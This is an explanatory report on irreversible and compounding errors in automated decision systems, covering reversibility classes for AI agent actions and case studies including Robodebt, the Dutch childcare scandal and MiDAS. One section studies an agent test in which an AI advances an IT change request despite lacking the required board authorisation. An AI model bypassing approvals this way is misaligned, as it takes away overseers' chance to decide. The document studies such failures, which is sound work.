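# Irreversible and compounding errors in automated decision systems

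## Which errors of automated decision systems are irreversible, and which compound?

Automated decision systems make decisions or help people make them. Governments use them to stop benefit payments and flag suspected fraud, police forces to plan patrols, banks to approve loans and hospitals to guide treatment. More recently, companies have begun to let AI agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions) edit records and change live databases.

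All automated decision systems make mistakes, as did the people who did the work before them. Many of these mistakes are noticed and corrected with little lasting effect. An irreversible error is a wrong decision whose effects nobody can fully undo with the means, authority and time available. A compounding error makes later errors more likely or larger, so the total harm grows faster than a count of separate mistakes would suggest. An error can be both irreversible and compounding, and many are neither.

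### What counts as an automated decision system

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an automated decision system broadly, as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". A system therefore counts even when an official makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only give an officer a score, a summary or a set of matched records. Systems that use fixed rules rather than AI also count if the rules stand in for judgment. But a program that limits a benefit to people aged 18 or over does not count if it applies exactly the limit in the regulation. Although the directive binds only Canadian federal departments, its definition works equally well for systems in a bank or a hospital.

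In 2025, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used a rule-based system to look for parents who had moved abroad and were still receiving Child Benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the Home Office matched benefit records against airline data and sent HMRC a list of claimants who appeared to have been out of the country for more than 12 weeks. After a few early checks, HMRC opened an enquiry, immediately suspended the payments and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of residence.

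A learned model's rule comes from data rather than being written by hand. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender. An algorithm learns from past loans how features such as a credit score relate to repayment, then estimates each new applicant's chance of repaying.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the agent confirms the patient's identity, asks about medical history and looks up the existing prescription in a national pharmacy database. It then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to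 a doctor. Unlike the lender's model, which produces one number, the agent takes several steps, the last of which can lead to a patient receiving a drug.

### Scores, thresholds and wrong decisions

Here, a model is a procedure that turns information about a case into a prediction. The prediction is often a score, such as 0.88 for an estimated 88% chance that an applicant will repay.

A decision threshold turns the score into a decision. In Pagan and colleagues' notation, the lender grants the loan (d = 1) if the predicted value ŷ is at least the threshold ȳ, and otherwise refuses it (d = 0). With a threshold of 0.90, the lender refuses the applicant who scored 0.88 and accepts one who scored 0.91, although the two scores hardly differ. HMRC's 12-week threshold worked the same way, with the length of the apparent absence as the score.

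A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags, and a false negative is a case it wrongly fails to flag. When HMRC looked for parents who had emigrated, a false positive was a UK resident who lost the payment, and a false negative was an emigrant who kept it. Changing the threshold usually reduces one type of error and increases the other. A 26-week rule, for example, would have spared more residents but missed more emigrants. Which error counts as a false positive depends on what the system predicts. If a lender's model predicts repayment, a false positive is a loan that isn't repaid, and a false negative is the refusal of someone who would have repaid.

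False positives were common in the Child Benefit exercise. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries. The National Audit Office estimated that 38% of the cases investigated were ineligible, while 59% were either eligible or removed because payroll records indicated a UK job. Some of these people had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home across the land border, which airline data does not record. The 12-week rule caused some of the false positives, and dropping a payroll check caused others. In an earlier pilot, experienced staff had checked payroll records before contacting anyone, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC dropped this check for the rollout because it had only temporary staff available and judged the check too complicated for them.

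The two kinds of error also differ in how easy they are to notice. A parent whose money stops will usually complain, and HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. But a parent who wrongly keeps the money has little reason to call. HMRC may have no contact with a claimant between the claim for a newborn and the child's sixteenth birthday, so such an error can go unnoticed and uncorrected for years.

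Retraining means fitting a model again on newer data, often data that the deployed model helped produce. For example, a lender might add last year's loans and their outcomes to its data and refit the model. A fixed rule like the 12-week limit doesn't change until someone rewrites it.

### Severity, reversibility and compounding

How much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, and whether it causes further errors are separate questions that are easily confused. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the actions of AI agents by how far someone can reverse them, and deliberately treat severity separately. An action that someone later reverses can still do serious harm in the meantime. Canada's directive combines severity and reversibility in a single scale of four impact levels, from slight and reversible to very high and irreversible. This simplifies paperwork but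 leaves no obvious place for harm that is severe but reversible, or slight but irreversible.

The Child Benefit suspensions were severe but largely repairable. At 2026–27 rates a family with three children receives £62.85 a week, and suddenly losing that hurts a poor household. HMRC told Parliament that it reinstated the awards of claimants who proved eligible and backdated their payments. Whether the error was fully reversible still depended on the household. A family with savings may have lost little beyond some time on the phone, but a family that fell behind on the rent could hope only for compensation, which doesn't undo all the effects of an error. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. That could mean there was little lasting damage, or that few people managed to show the financial loss or distress HMRC required before it would pay.

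Even small errors can be irreversible. If an agent posts a mildly embarrassing remark to a public channel, its owner can delete the message, but, as Waghmare and Sufi point out, the readers may still know what it contained. *A categorical error sensitivity index (ISEC)* (2026) describes another case, in data entry, where a typing error leaves an entry equally close to two valid categories. For example, a clerk might type "A1" where the valid codes are A12 and A13. If both codes are about equally common, software that compares only spelling and frequency cannot tell which one the clerk meant. Unless the original form survives, the intended code cannot be recovered, though in most cases the error matters very little.

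An error can also be severe and irreversible without compounding. If a system renewed a drug that had become dangerous for one patient, it could cause permanent injury, but the error need not lead to a wrong decision about anybody else.

An error that is easy to correct can also compound. A wrong allergy in a medical record takes seconds to correct, but until someone does, every clinician and program that relies on the record uses false information. Correcting the entry does not change the decisions they have already made.

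### Two systems with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each decide 100,000 cases and get 2% of them, or 2,000, wrong. Staff at A reverse every error within a day. Staff at B reverse 1,800 within a day but never reverse the other 200, each of which triggers one further wrong decision that also stands. B is left with 400 uncorrected errors, while A has none.

| | System A | System B |
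|---|---:|---:|
| Original cases | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions among them | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy on the original cases | 98% | 98% |
| Original errors reversed within a day | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Original errors never reversed | 0 | 200 |
| Further wrong decisions | 0 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions left standing | 0 | 400 |

The two systems are equally accurate on the original cases. Suppose that every wrong decision does one unit of harm for each day it stands, and that the further errors begin on the same day as the originals. After a year, A has caused at most 2,000 units of harm. B has caused 147,800, about 74 times A's maximum, with 1,800 from the errors that staff reversed and 146,000 (400 × 365) from the others. Yet an error at B does no more harm on its first day than an error at A.

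The figure of 400 assumes that each chain stops after one further error. If each further error set off another, and nobody reversed those either, B would gain 200 lasting errors per round and have 2,200 after ten rounds. If staff instead caught nine in ten of the further errors before they led to anything, the total would level off at about 222 lasting errors (200 + 20 + 2 and so on). The growth depends on how many new errors each error produces on average. At one, the total rises by the same amount each round, and above one, it rises by more each round.

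### Along a sequence and around a loop

Errors grow through two kinds of connection, which Pagan and colleagues describe with terms from the study of dynamical systems, or systems that change over time. In a series connection, the output of one system is the input of the next, so an error can pass from step to step. In a feedback connection, the output returns as an input to an earlier part of the same system, so an error can alter people or data in the world and then re-enter the system.

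Under Australia's rules for job seekers, the same error does more harm the further a person is through the penalty process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes this process, which runs on a largely automated computer system. People on income support must complete tasks such as job applications and appointments. When someone misses a task without a valid reason, a contractor known as an employment services provider can record a demerit point. After the fifth point, the agency Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. Anyone it judges capable enters the Penalty Zone, where a further failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, the next costs two weeks', and a third ends the payment, with a four-week wait before it can resume. Wrongly dismissing a good excuse therefore adds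 one demerit point at the first stage but takes away at least four weeks' income at the final stage. Points recorded in error also bring a person closer to these larger penalties.

Job seekers cannot have those five demerits reviewed, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), but later checks found many errors. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27% of them. In three months of 2024, it found that 51% of the job seekers it assessed were not capable of meeting their job plans. Those people returned to the start with no demerits, so for many a late check stopped the penalties from compounding. At the final stage, the computer system automatically cancelled the payments of 964 people, although since 2022 the law had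 required a person to consider their circumstances first. The Ombudsman says only that earlier review might have changed the outcome for these people.

Correcting an error partway through a sequence of decisions does not always make the rest of the sequence safe. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examined 150 cases in which a clinical AI made a first error while managing a patient between admission and discharge. A correction with clinical content resolved 73.6% of those errors, but only 39.6% of the cases reached a safe recovery, defined as a defensible decision with no new potentially unsafe problem within the next two checkpoints. In 21.4% of the cases, the AI fixed the error and then ran into a new potentially unsafe problem. Some of those problems might have come up anyway, so the gap between the correction and safe recovery rates does not measure compounding alone. Still, a count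 of corrected errors overstates how many patients were out of danger.

Errors can compound through a feedback loop. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rates an applicant as likely to default. The lender grants the loan but charges more interest, the higher payments make default more likely, and the borrower defaults. If the lender then retrains the model on that outcome, the original mistake enters the data as a correct prediction. The harm also reaches later applicants who resemble the borrower, because the retrained model will judge them. Even if the model never changes, the default lowers the borrower's credit score, which counts against them at the next application.

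A feedback loop can reduce an error instead of compounding it. Pagan and colleagues simulated an online platform that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. As users responded to its recommendations, the platform gathered more accurate information and the bias shrank. The simulation used simple assumptions, but it shows that feedback alone does not determine whether an error will grow.

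Several questions remain open. What must be true of an action, and of whoever tries to reverse it, for the reversal to work? What did people get back after governments admitted that automated decisions had wrongly taken their money? How quickly do small errors add up over a task with hundreds of steps? Does more data help when a model learns from data shaped by its own decisions? If accuracy does not distinguish system A from system B, what should a tester measure? When should a system ask someone before acting?

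## What makes an error impossible to undo?

A deleted file takes a few seconds to restore if someone has a backup, and perhaps months of work to recreate if nobody does. The same action can be easy to undo in one office and impossible in another. Waghmare and Sufi give three requirements for exact restoration, a return to the earlier state with nothing missing. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must be able to write that state back without anybody else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

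### Four errors against the three requirements

Suppose an AI agent deletes a spreadsheet from a shared folder. If the folder keeps old versions and the agent has permission to restore them, it can put the spreadsheet back at once. A log of who deleted what and when is not enough to restore the spreadsheet, because it doesn't contain the figures. If only an administrator can open the backups, the file may still come back, but the agent cannot undo its own mistake. And if a client has already received a report that left out the spreadsheet's figures, restoring the file does not correct the report.

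A sent message often meets the first two requirements, since the sender can delete it, but it fails the third once an outsider reads it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat any deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible.

A payment can be impossible to undo even though the bank has an exact record of the earlier balances. The payer cannot take money back out of someone else's account, and the payee may already have spent it. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate ordinary software through its screens, lists completed financial settlements among irreversible actions. Even if the payee refunds the full sum, the payer may have incurred overdraft charges in the meantime.

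Wrongful arrest is the worst case because releasing someone can't restore the time they spent in detention. In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old in Tennessee, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. The police suspected her of bank thefts in North Dakota after an alleged facial recognition match. She spent six months in detention and is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years.

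### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi use the requirements to sort the actions of AI agents into five classes. Most of the examples below come from their registry of tools that agents can use.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent has changed | Reading rows from a database |
| R1 | Restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has observed | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
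| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Sending a message to an outsider |

An action's class depends on who takes it and in what setting. A deletion may be R1 for an administrator who can open the backups, but it is R3 for an agent that has to ask the administrator. When an action has several effects, the one that is hardest to reverse determines its class, so an edit that also emails the file to a client is R4. Any action that the classification software doesn't recognise is also R4.

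Of the 536 tools in the registry, 333 change nothing and are in R0. Of the other 203, 115 are in R4 and only 31 in R1. Many of these tools already carry labels under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software. Those labels mainly show developers whether a tool only reads or might destroy something, and they cannot express compensation. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the labels into their own classes, all 13 of the R2 tools they could compare landed in a different class.

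The registry's classes are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, declined to rate two for lack of evidence, and agreed with the draft class on only 75 of the other 148. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat this as a measure of accuracy, because Sufi is one of the two authors and mostly approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. The direction of the disagreement is still informative, because Sufi moved 67 tools to a higher class and only six to a lower one. Of the 31 tools drafted as R1, Sufi kept just one there. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could carry out the recovery. A "restorable" rating seems easy to assign but much harder to defend when someone asks about the second and third requirements.

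### Restoration and compensation

R1 requires restoration, while R2 allows compensation, which leaves some difference behind, though it can be tiny. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in the database program SQLite and then removed it, SQLite kept an empty internal table that hadn't been there before. The database was therefore not fully restored, although few users would notice or care.

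Database engineers have accepted for decades that a system can sometimes compensate for completed work without fully undoing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long job into smaller transactions. Either all of them finish, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the completed ones. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* gives the example of booking a car, a flight and a hotel for a trip. If the hotel booking fails, the system cancels the car and the flight, but this does not necessarily return the database to its original state. The airline might have turned away another customer while the seat was booked.

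An "undo" button can hide the difference between compensating for an action and restoring the earlier state. *Task-State Governance* describes an agent that sends a mistaken notification and then a cancellation. The recipient now has two messages, whereas exact restoration would leave none. The paper's design therefore shows the user, before any rollback, which effects the system cannot compensate for automatically.

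*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) distinguishes three responses to people harmed by AI systems. Recourse halts the harm, repair returns the person to a prior state, and reparation compensates them. When the UK tax authority wrongly suspended Child Benefit, restarting the payments was recourse, backdating them was repair, and the compensation it paid to a few claimants was reparation.

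Under international rules drafted by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body, a state that has done wrong must restore the earlier situation unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. In those cases, it owes compensation instead. Practical difficulty and administrative obstacles do not count as impossibility. These rules cover wrongs between states, but the distinction between difficulty and impossibility is just as useful for a benefits agency. For example, having to reopen 20,000 files makes an error tedious to repair but does not by itself make it impossible to undo.

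The Commission also notes that lawyers define restoration as either bringing back the situation before the wrong or creating the situation that would exist now if the wrong had never happened. The Commission adopts the first definition, under which releasing a wrongly detained person is restoration in its simplest form. Release is not nearly enough under the second definition because it could not give Lipps back the six months she lost.

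### Undoing an error without undoing later work

Even for a text file, a fix can meet one definition and not the other. Suppose an agent makes a bad edit to a shared document, and a colleague then improves a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent began returns the document to exactly how it was before the error, but it also erases the colleague's work.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this case with four small files and three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first method restores the whole saved copy, even if the file has changed since the agent's edit. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since then. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tries to remove only what the agent changed. Each result in the table held for all four files.

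| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Recovers the original | Recovers the original | Recovers the original |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

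When a colleague's later edit was on the same line as the error, no method both removed the error and kept the edit. The two careful methods stopped and left the decision to a person.

Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code, stores changes in units called commits. One common way to undo a commit is to step back by one. This worked for an ordinary commit, but when a colleague had made another commit after the agent's, it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file survived on disk. The undo also failed when the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work. It restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

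In one SQLite test, an agent created a table and a colleague added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its initial state but also destroyed the colleague's row. A tester who compared only the states before the error and after the recovery would have recorded a complete success. In another test, the agent overwrote a value, and SQLite's rollback command couldn't undo the change because it had already been committed. Because the experimenters had saved the old value beforehand, they could write it back without disturbing a later change to another row. When someone had since changed the same row, a safeguard kept the newer value.

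All these tests used small, invented files and databases, and the edits were made one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results do not measure how often an undo fails in ordinary use. They do show that the existence of an undo command is weak evidence that an action is reversible. For example, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text typed into a plain box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

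### Is a bypassed approval irreversible?

Sometimes an error seems to remain a wrong even when the data is easy to restore. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) found damage in every family of AI models it tested, and it distinguishes two kinds of irreversible damage. Substrate-irreversible damage cannot be undone with the agent's tools, such as a deleted record or a notification sent externally. Governance-irreversible damage comes from an action that the tools could reverse but the agent had no authority to take.

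In Khurdi's main test, the agent is instructed to reopen an incident and advance a request for a change to a company's IT systems. The record states that the Change Advisory Board, which approves such changes, must authorise this one, but it contains no authorisation. The agent should reopen the incident but not advance the request. If it advances the request anyway, anyone with access can quickly reset the status field. Khurdi nevertheless calls the damage irreversible, because resetting the field "does not restore an authorization that was never obtained".

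This is true, but there was no authorisation before the agent acted either, so there is none to restore. If someone resets the field before anybody relies on it, the systems are as they were and the board can still decide. It will still be a fact that the agent ignored the board, but every past act leaves such a fact behind, even when someone has completely undone its effects.

If engineers carry out a change before the board approves it, the change may delete data or interrupt a service, and that damage is irreversible for the ordinary reasons. Even if the change does no damage, the board may lose the chance to refuse it beforehand. When the board is asked to approve a change that is already running, it has to consider the consequences of stopping it.

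International law's remedy for a skipped procedure is to go back and carry it out. The International Law Commission cites the 2001 *LaGrand* case, in which a state had failed to notify foreign prisoners of their rights under the treaty on consular relations. The court held that if a severe penalty followed such a failure, the state would have to reconsider the conviction in light of the violation. The Commission counts this as a form of restoration, even though the prisoner may not get a different outcome. Similarly, a company can reset the field and put the request before the board. In the case of the Australian job seekers, a computer system cancelled their payments without the required human decision. Repaying the money would address one part of that wrong, and making a proper decision would address the other.

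Bypassing an approval is therefore better treated as a separate wrong, which may or may not be irreversible. Khurdi is right to count it as damage, because a tester who checked only whether the data could be restored would see nothing serious in an agent ignoring the board. But calling every bypass irreversible obscures the cases in which a late hearing would still help.

### Losses without a saved copy

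People can copy a program's state, but not a person's time, health, reputation or family life. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can change course in the middle of a task, leaves time out of an agent's state because it treats time spent as a sunk cost that plays no role in deciding what to roll back. This makes sense for a program, but for someone in jail, the lost time is much of the harm.

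*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) grades harms by how hard they are for people to overcome, from irritation and time spent correcting information, through extra costs and stress, to long-term illness and death. It also covers whether some groups would find the same harm harder to overcome. If a scheduling system wrongly cancels a scan, a healthy patient loses a morning, but someone with a growing tumour may miss the chance of early treatment.

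Reputation depends on what other people remember, so correcting an error may not restore it. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in Kentucky in 2024 after a facial recognition match connected him with a check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge has refused to dismiss his lawsuit against the detective. Dropping the charges ended the criminal case, but not everyone who heard about the arrest will learn that they were dropped. A parent who spends half a year in jail also loses that time with their child, and no later correction can restore it.

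A court can award money for such losses, but money may not make up for them. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) argues that people do not value a friendship or a child on the same scale as money, and that losing something unique is irreversible in a sense that its price does not capture. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) adds that a loss can be irreparable because what others can do is not enough, and that outsiders may never know whether their help is enough. If Lipps wins the full $10 million, the money may help her a great deal, but it will not undo the error.

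Some decisions also change what a person goes on to do. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system that ranks people or recommends paths to them can close off futures, so the damage goes beyond a single bad decision. Suppose a school's software wrongly tells a 17-year-old that she is unlikely to succeed in medicine, and she studies accounting instead. If the school finds the mistake ten years later, it can correct the score, but it cannot determine whether she would have become a doctor or been happier. The International Law Commission chose its narrower definition of restoration partly to avoid hypothetical questions like these, but under that definition she would get back only a corrected score.

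### Errors that nobody finds in time

Even an error that would be easy to repair remains if nobody notices it. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes a job applicant whom an algorithm excludes from an interview. The employer could correct this with one phone call, but the applicant may not know that an algorithm made the choice. To win a claim, the applicant would have to show that the product was flawed, which takes expertise and access to the model and its training data. Lipps and Osorio at least knew that something had gone wrong, and both had evidence. Lacsina reports in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* that bank records helped to clear Lipps and that the police acknowledged errors in their investigation.

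Finding an error may not reveal what it caused. Suppose an agent that pays a company's invoices learns that the bank details it has stored for a supplier are false. It can easily correct them, but if it kept no record of which payments relied on those details, nobody knows which payments to investigate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered, and that most of them did not keep the records needed for it.

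Delay also makes errors harder to repair, because backups expire and other people begin to rely on the mistaken decision. In the *Forests of Central Rhodope* case of 1933, which the International Law Commission discusses, a claimant had wrongly lost a share in some forests. The arbitrator did not order their return, partly because the forests had changed and other people had since acquired rights to them. The Commission adds that the result may depend on whether those people acted in good faith and without notice of the claim.

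The rejected job applicant has the same problem. For a week or two, the employer can correct the mistake by adding another interview. Once someone else has started work, giving the applicant the job means taking it from a person who did nothing wrong. The new employee is like the colleague who edited the agent's document, but merging can't resolve this conflict because only one person can hold the post.

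### The objection that nothing can be undone

Strictly speaking, every act is irreversible because time runs in one direction, so in this sense the word can't distinguish one error from another. Sunstein gives the example of a man called Jones who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working. He can work tomorrow, but he can't get that afternoon back. Deleting a file is irreversible in the same sense, even if someone restores it, because the ten seconds they spent restoring it are gone.

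Sunstein replies that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse an effect. Spiekermann's *Irreversible loss* (2022) also rejects the conclusion that irreversibility is an empty notion, and offers a conception of it that avoids that conclusion. Manson's *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007) separates the thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word. The objection relies on something close to the thermodynamic sense, but someone deciding whether to let an agent delete files needs the economic one.

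Even a mistake that can be fixed takes time that nobody gets back, but the amount of time affects whether people should try to prevent it. Suppose an agent is about to delete 1,000 old files and is wrong about ten of them. A person could catch all ten by checking every file for a minute, which would take almost 17 hours. If a backup exists and each recovery takes five minutes, fixing the mistakes takes 50 minutes, so checking isn't worthwhile. If there is no backup and each lost file takes eight hours to recreate, fixing them takes 80 hours, so checking is well worth the time.

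The cost of recovery does not fully determine how serious an error is, since a permanent loss can be trivial, as in Sunstein's example of losing a wisdom tooth. Judgments of that cost also depend partly on who makes them. *Revisable by Design* counts an action as irreversible when no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, and the organisation that made the error has a reason to call the cost prohibitive. The International Law Commission guards against this by excusing a state from restoration only when the burden is gravely disproportionate, and by favouring the injured side when the balance is unclear.

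## What did wrongful automated debt and fraud decisions leave behind?

Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan have each had to try to refund tens of thousands of people or more after wrongly accusing them of owing money or committing fraud. They paid back large sums, often years late, even though refunds should be one of the easier repairs because agencies usually have a record of how much they took and from whom. Inquiries and news reports have also linked the accusations to bankruptcies, lost homes, children being taken into care and suicides, though the evidence for some of these links is much stronger than for others.

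### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023, and the law blog barnoldlaw reproduced the commission's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). For years before Robodebt, the department had compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year by hand and could ask employers for details before claiming any money back. Under Robodebt, the department planned to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, almost entirely online, and left recipients to explain them.

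If someone didn't reply, or couldn't disprove the employer's figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. It then recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit. But the law based each payment on what a person actually earned in that fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 evenly over 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her employer reports only her annual total, so the software divides it by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight. In this simplified example, the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100.

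| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual income | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | Not claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$400 |

The software calculates that the department overpaid her by A$200 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$2,600. The scheme's 10% penalty raises the demand to A$2,860, although she owes nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have divided her earnings by 13 and found no debt. Averaging would also have worked for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight of the year. It fails when income is uneven within the stated period, as it is for many casual workers. An analyst who prepared a report for the commission wrote in Austaxpolicy that students were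 particularly at risk because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Replying did not always help. In its first letter, the department asked people to confirm their employer's figure for the year, which was often correct, but didn't warn them that it would then average that figure. Many others never replied, including about 60% of recipients in the 2015 pilots. The department had only old addresses for some people who had left benefits. It also asked about income from up to five years earlier, although it advised people on its website to keep payslips for six months. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

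The department tested averaging before the scheme began. Its 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of the differences may have been small, and some people had received too much, so 95% is not the share of people who owed nothing. In early 2017, the department announced that about 80% of its letters had ended in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% the error rate. But the 80% included letters that led to false debts, so the critics' figure was probably far too low.

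### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

In September 2016, the Department of Human Services began sending 20,000 notices a week, and by December newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews such decisions, began to set debts aside, and on 8 March 2017 one member held that averaging was unlawful. The department complied in each case but kept averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who reported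 in April 2017 that the system's debts were accurate given the available information. Ministers relied on that report for the next two years.

A woman named Masterton brought the first of two Federal Court challenges in 2019. Rather than defend averaging in court, the department recalculated her debt to zero in the hope that the case would end. This corrected the error for her but left the rule in place for hundreds of thousands of others. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged data in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that such data could not prove a debt. That was nearly three years after the public outcry and five years after the first legal warning.

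### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax office stopped the childcare benefits of tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019 and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The requirement to repay everything was the most damaging rule. A parent who had received €10,000 and made a mistake affecting €100 of it would have had to repay the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed only €100.

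The Raad van State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this "all or nothing" approach for years. The court later apologised for taking a strict line for too long, as DutchNews.nl reported in *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021). The tax office also used a risk-scoring model to help choose which claims to check. A wrong score could put a family under investigation, but the model didn't set the size of the debt.

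No overall error rate exists for the Dutch accusations. It is also hard to tell how many began with the model, because many parents never learned why the tax office suspected them. In January 2026, NL Times reported that the government had refused to explain to parents why it had labelled them fraudsters.

The broadcaster RTL made the scandal public in 2018, about 14 years after the earliest cases. Sandra Palmen, a civil servant, had urged ministers in 2017 to compensate all the victims but was ignored, according to DutchNews.nl's *Former civil servant takes over child benefit scandal portfolio* (2024). In 2024, she became the junior minister in charge of compensating them.

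The number of victims depends on the definition of a victim. DutchNews.nl (2024) reported that 68,376 people had applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023. The finance ministry had given 95% of them a light initial check and recognised 33,335 as victims, about half of those checked.

### MiDAS in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide fraud cases. MiDAS identified people who seemed to have received money improperly, issued findings of intentional misrepresentation and added large fines. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person check the results, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). A mismatch between two records may show that a payment was wrong, but it is weak evidence that the claimant lied.

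MiDAS is known for a 93% error rate, but that figure appears to cover only the fraud findings that no human reviewed. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported that the system produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases and that an initial state review found 93% of them wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* applied the 93% only to findings without human review, and reported that the state had so far confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. The figures are consistent if the computer alone decided roughly 22,000 cases, since 93% of 22,000 is about 20,500. The count of false findings was expected to rise as the review continued, and the state has since acknowledged that the system accused about 40,000 people of fraud.

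Similarly, a state auditor found that only 8% of appeals ended with the fraud confirmed, as Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reported. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this figure can't be applied to everyone accused. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency failed to notify people properly, which kept them from appealing in time.

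Claimants in Michigan were suing by 2015, within two years of the first automated fraud decisions, so the errors came to light faster there than in the Netherlands. But a court gave final approval to the main compensation settlement only in January 2024.

### How one wrong finding led to others

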